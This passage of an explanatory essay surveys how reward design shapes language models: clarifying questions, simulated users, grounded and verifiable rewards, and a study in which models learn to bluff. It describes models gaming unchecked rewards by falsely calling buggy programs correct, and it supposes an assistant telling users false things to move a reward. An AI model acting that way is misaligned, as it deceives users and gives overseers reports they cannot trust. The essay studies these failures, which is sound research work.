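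The same study built a test from 1,740 opening prompts, some of which called for a question in reply. Seven older models responded suitably to 96 per cent of the prompts that needed no question and to 2 per cent of the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a small model to predict from the prompt alone whether the user would run into trouble, and used its predictions to tell Llama 3.1 8B when to ask. Llama scored 54 per cent overall, while unaided models averaged 23 per cent. A similar predictor had selected the test's prompts, which gave the method an advantage. Even so, Llama could evidently ask a suitable question when told that one was needed.

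### Success of a whole conversation

Suppose 60 per cent of the people who make a certain request want one thing and 40 per cent want another. A model that answers at once can be right 60 per cent of the time, while one that asks first can be right every time. If a right answer earns 1 point and we subtract 0.1 for the user's extra turn, asking scores 0.9 and answering at once averages 0.6. If 95 per cent of people want the same thing, answering at once is better, averaging 0.95. A reward for immediate success gives a clarifying question zero in both cases, so it can't teach a model when to ask.

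Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, designed a reward that can. After the model writes a reply $m$, another language model plays the user and the two continue the conversation for a few turns. They do this several times, and the reply earns the average result:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R(h, m, f \mid g)\right],$$

where $h$ is the conversation before the reply, $f$ is a simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The score $R$ adds success at the task to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length.

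In one example, a user wanted a program to split a text file into words. The original Llama 3.1 8B wrote one that also removed capital letters, punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained version first asked about the user's requirements. A judge that scored single replies rated the program as more helpful than the questions, but the questions received a much higher reward based on the whole conversation.

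With simulated users, training raised success on programming tasks from 9.3 to 13.0 per cent and on hard mathematics problems from 11.0 to 16.5 per cent. The original model reached 11.0 and 12.5 per cent when prompted to ask questions. A version trained only on stored conversations reached 12.3 and 15.5 per cent, so on-policy training added little. That small advantage is uncertain, because the on-policy version also trained for longer and its lead in mathematics was only two of 200 problems.

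On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent before training, but also on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent. If one question in ten were ambiguous, the original model would choose correctly between asking and answering for 83 per cent of questions, and the trained model for 70 per cent. The training seems to have increased how often the model asks more than it improved the model's judgement about when to ask.

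In a study with 201 participants, those who wrote a document with the trained assistant were nonetheless more satisfied than those who used the original one, and spent 10 per cent less time on the document. One user of the original assistant complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

These gains depend on the simulated user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges and scoring rules, changing only the simulated user. For one copy, they told an ordinary chat model to act like a person. For another, they fine-tuned the same chat model on messages from real users.

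The assistant trained with the role-playing model improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points out of 100 in conversations with that model. But real people preferred it to the original assistant only 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user 58 per cent of the time. The feedback depended on the assistant's own replies in both cases, so that can't explain the difference. What the assistant learned depended on how closely the simulated user resembled real users. CollabLLM's simulated user was also a role-playing model, but its training did help with real people, perhaps because its reward included success at a task.

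Suh and colleagues also found that, on a test built from real conversations, the better assistant gave clearer and more specific answers, but its numerical accuracy and its code did not change significantly. Its reward came entirely from language models' opinions of the conversation, with no independent check on its calculations or code. We should expect this result if a model learns what its reward depends on and little else.

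Other researchers have rewarded questions or restraint more directly. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded the quality of a model's clarifying questions and ignored whether it completed the task, yet the model's success rate was still 80 per cent higher than the original model's. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) added a reward for holding back, to discourage models from answering before the user has supplied all the details. According to *ICPO* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes this habit worse, because it makes a model less likely to ask questions or express uncertainty. In that paper, changing the reward improved results in long conversations by 75 per cent on average.

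Longer exchanges also let a model learn from its own mistakes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents' gains came mainly from getting through long tasks and recovering from errors, not from consistently better individual actions. The benefit shrank or reversed when the agents had fewer turns. A child who rephrases after a caregiver's "Hm?" is practising the same kind of recovery.

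### Outcomes in the world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that models should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They criticize "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good before seeing its results. For example, an expert could approve a cake recipe after reading it, but Silver and Sutton would rather have somebody bake the cake and report how it tastes.

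Silver and Sutton mainly argue that prejudgement limits what a model can learn. If a rater doesn't recognise a good strategy, the model gets no reward for finding it. A model trained on the expert opinions of 1,000 years ago would have learned that period's mistakes about physics, which people corrected only by testing ideas against the world. They point to AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and produced 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

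They call rewards "grounded" when they come from the environment, such as heart rate, exam results or the strength of a new material. "Grounded" here describes the source of the reward, which is a different sense from referential or communicative grounding. Physics World, reporting on a talk by Silver, compares learning from such rewards to a baby exploring its world. That comparison fits the babies who found that babbling moved a toy car better than it fits the toddlers who learned "meeping" from an adult.

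The argument about the ceiling is convincing when the outcome itself is what we care about. It is less convincing when we care about truth, partly because Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes sales, profit, visits and likes. These are real events, but a false claim can produce them. The assistant in the simulated shop that told customers what they wanted to hear might well have sold more televisions. Silver and Sutton also suggest that users' satisfaction could determine how a system combines its other rewards, in which case the reward would again ultimately depend on approval.

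Even a reward based on a physical measurement can reinforce false statements. Suppose a fitness assistant is rewarded when the user's resting heart rate falls. It might tell the user, falsely, that missing a single run will undo a month of training. If this persuades the user to run and their resting heart rate falls, the assistant is still rewarded, because the reward depends on the user's heart rate and not on whether the claim about training is true.

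### When the check covers only the final answer

Verifiable rewards avoid the problem of the fitness assistant when the program checks the model's answer itself. In mathematics, the reward for answering "17" depends on whether 17 is right. But the check usually covers only questions that have an answer, and only the last line of the reasoning.

Both gaps seem to matter. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions, because the reward did not discourage confident replies. Adding invented mathematics problems with no solution to the training reduced this effect, so the models could learn to decline when training encouraged it.

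*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared twelve models on three tests of false or unsupported statements and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more. A comparison between different models can't show that the reward alone was responsible. Experiments that change the reward give better reason to suspect it. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalised unsupported reasoning steps while still rewarding the valid parts of failed attempts. Several models then hallucinated less, and their answers were at least as accurate as before. *KnowRL* (2025) similarly scores the factual accuracy of the reasoning as well as the answer.

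The results suggest that the benefit of checking some claims doesn't automatically extend to claims that aren't checked, and that a model rewarded only for right answers can become overconfident about the unchecked claims. They don't show that verifiable rewards make models less truthful in general.

### Robots and successful action

A robot's reward can depend directly on objects rather than on sentences about them, for example on whether a cup ends up on a shelf. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that train on images, language, readings of the robot's own position, and records of its movements. They think training keeps at least some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that bring about the intended result. On the selection theory of reference, those states are therefore good candidates for being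 about cups and shelves.

On the same theory, a body is neither sufficient nor necessary to ground meaning. A language model that only translates commands for a separate robot controller gains no new reference from the robot's movements, because nothing has selected the model's states for helping actions succeed. Training on text, which requires no body, can select states for factual accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training for control might produce states whose content doesn't match any human concept. For example, a robot's state might track something like "can be gripped from the left", which covers some cups and some shoes.

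A training signal can also depend on the facts without being contingent when a model learns from recorded movements. Suppose engineers record a person guiding a robot arm, keep only the attempts that put a cup on a shelf, and train a model to imitate them. The training data depends on whether the cup reached the shelf, but not on anything the model did. If the robot then practises by itself and learns from its successes, the training becomes contingent as well.

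### The same average pay, with and without a check

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, came close to separating contingency from dependence on the facts. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a Python program is correct. If it says the program is buggy, it must give an input on which the program fails, which a computer can check. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the answer "correct" earns a fixed reward without a check. The model therefore always gets that reward for calling a buggy program correct.

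Most of their experiments used logic puzzles with the same structure. The model had to say whether a goal followed from a set of rules. The claim that it did follow earned a payment $b$ even without a proof. The claim that it didn't earned a larger payment $r$, but only if the model also listed everything that did follow and a checker accepted the list. If the model's lists pass with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average. Leaving aside the influence of the puzzles where the goal does follow, training favours honesty when

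$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

In one set of runs, 77 per cent of a model's lists passed at first, and $r$ was about 1.23 times $b$. An honest attempt therefore earned, on average, 0.95 times as much reward as a bluff, and the model began to bluff more. But the checker rewarded only valid lists, so the lists also got better. Once about 87 per cent of them passed, an honest attempt earned 1.07 times as much as a bluff.

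For comparison, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a lottery that gave the honest verdict a reward of $r$ at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. Both rewards had the same average at the start and depended on which verdict the model gave, but only the checker's reward also depended on whether the list was valid. The lottery suits this question better than a yoked control, which would ignore the model's behaviour altogether.

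All four models trained with the checker fell towards bluffing and then recovered, giving the honest verdict on 68 to 85 per cent of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. All four trained with the lottery ended up bluffing almost every time. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, five models trained with the checker stayed honest or recovered and two ended in between, while all nine trained with the lottery collapsed.

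The checker alone did not keep models from collapsing when an honest attempt started at 0.80 times the value of a bluff. At 1.07 times, the one model trained with the lottery stayed honest too, though its lists did not improve. Rewarding the honest verdict too much caused a different problem. In the programming task, when an honest attempt started at three times the value of a bluff, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. All of these models were small, with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and many of the results come from only one or two runs.

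Bottman and Oblomkov's "honesty" measures only whether verdicts are truthful, so they also used a probe to see what the collapsed models still represented. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning and then froze it. In ten collapsed models, it still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, although its original cut-off now classified most of the false claims as true. These models gave the same verdict on nearly every puzzle, so a probe that tracked only the verdict would have had little information for telling the puzzles apart. It could still have detected slight differences in how strongly each model leaned towards that verdict. Most likely, training changed what the models reported but left much of their internal distinction between the two kinds of puzzle in place.

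The word "interactive" is too broad to distinguish training with the lottery from training with the checker. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to any loop in which a model acts and gets feedback from people, databases, tools, other models or an environment, a definition that covers both. Interaction matters for learning to ask questions, because the value of a question depends on what the other person says next. For learning to tell the truth, it matters more that the reward depends on the facts the model is talking about, because a reward can depend entirely on a model's behaviour without depending on whether what it says is true.

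Making the reward depend on the model's own attempts still helps with truth, because checking them exposes the mistakes that this particular model makes. But this only works for claims that a person or program can check. For a claim like "this program has no bugs", the reward often has to depend on whether the answer looks right to a judge.
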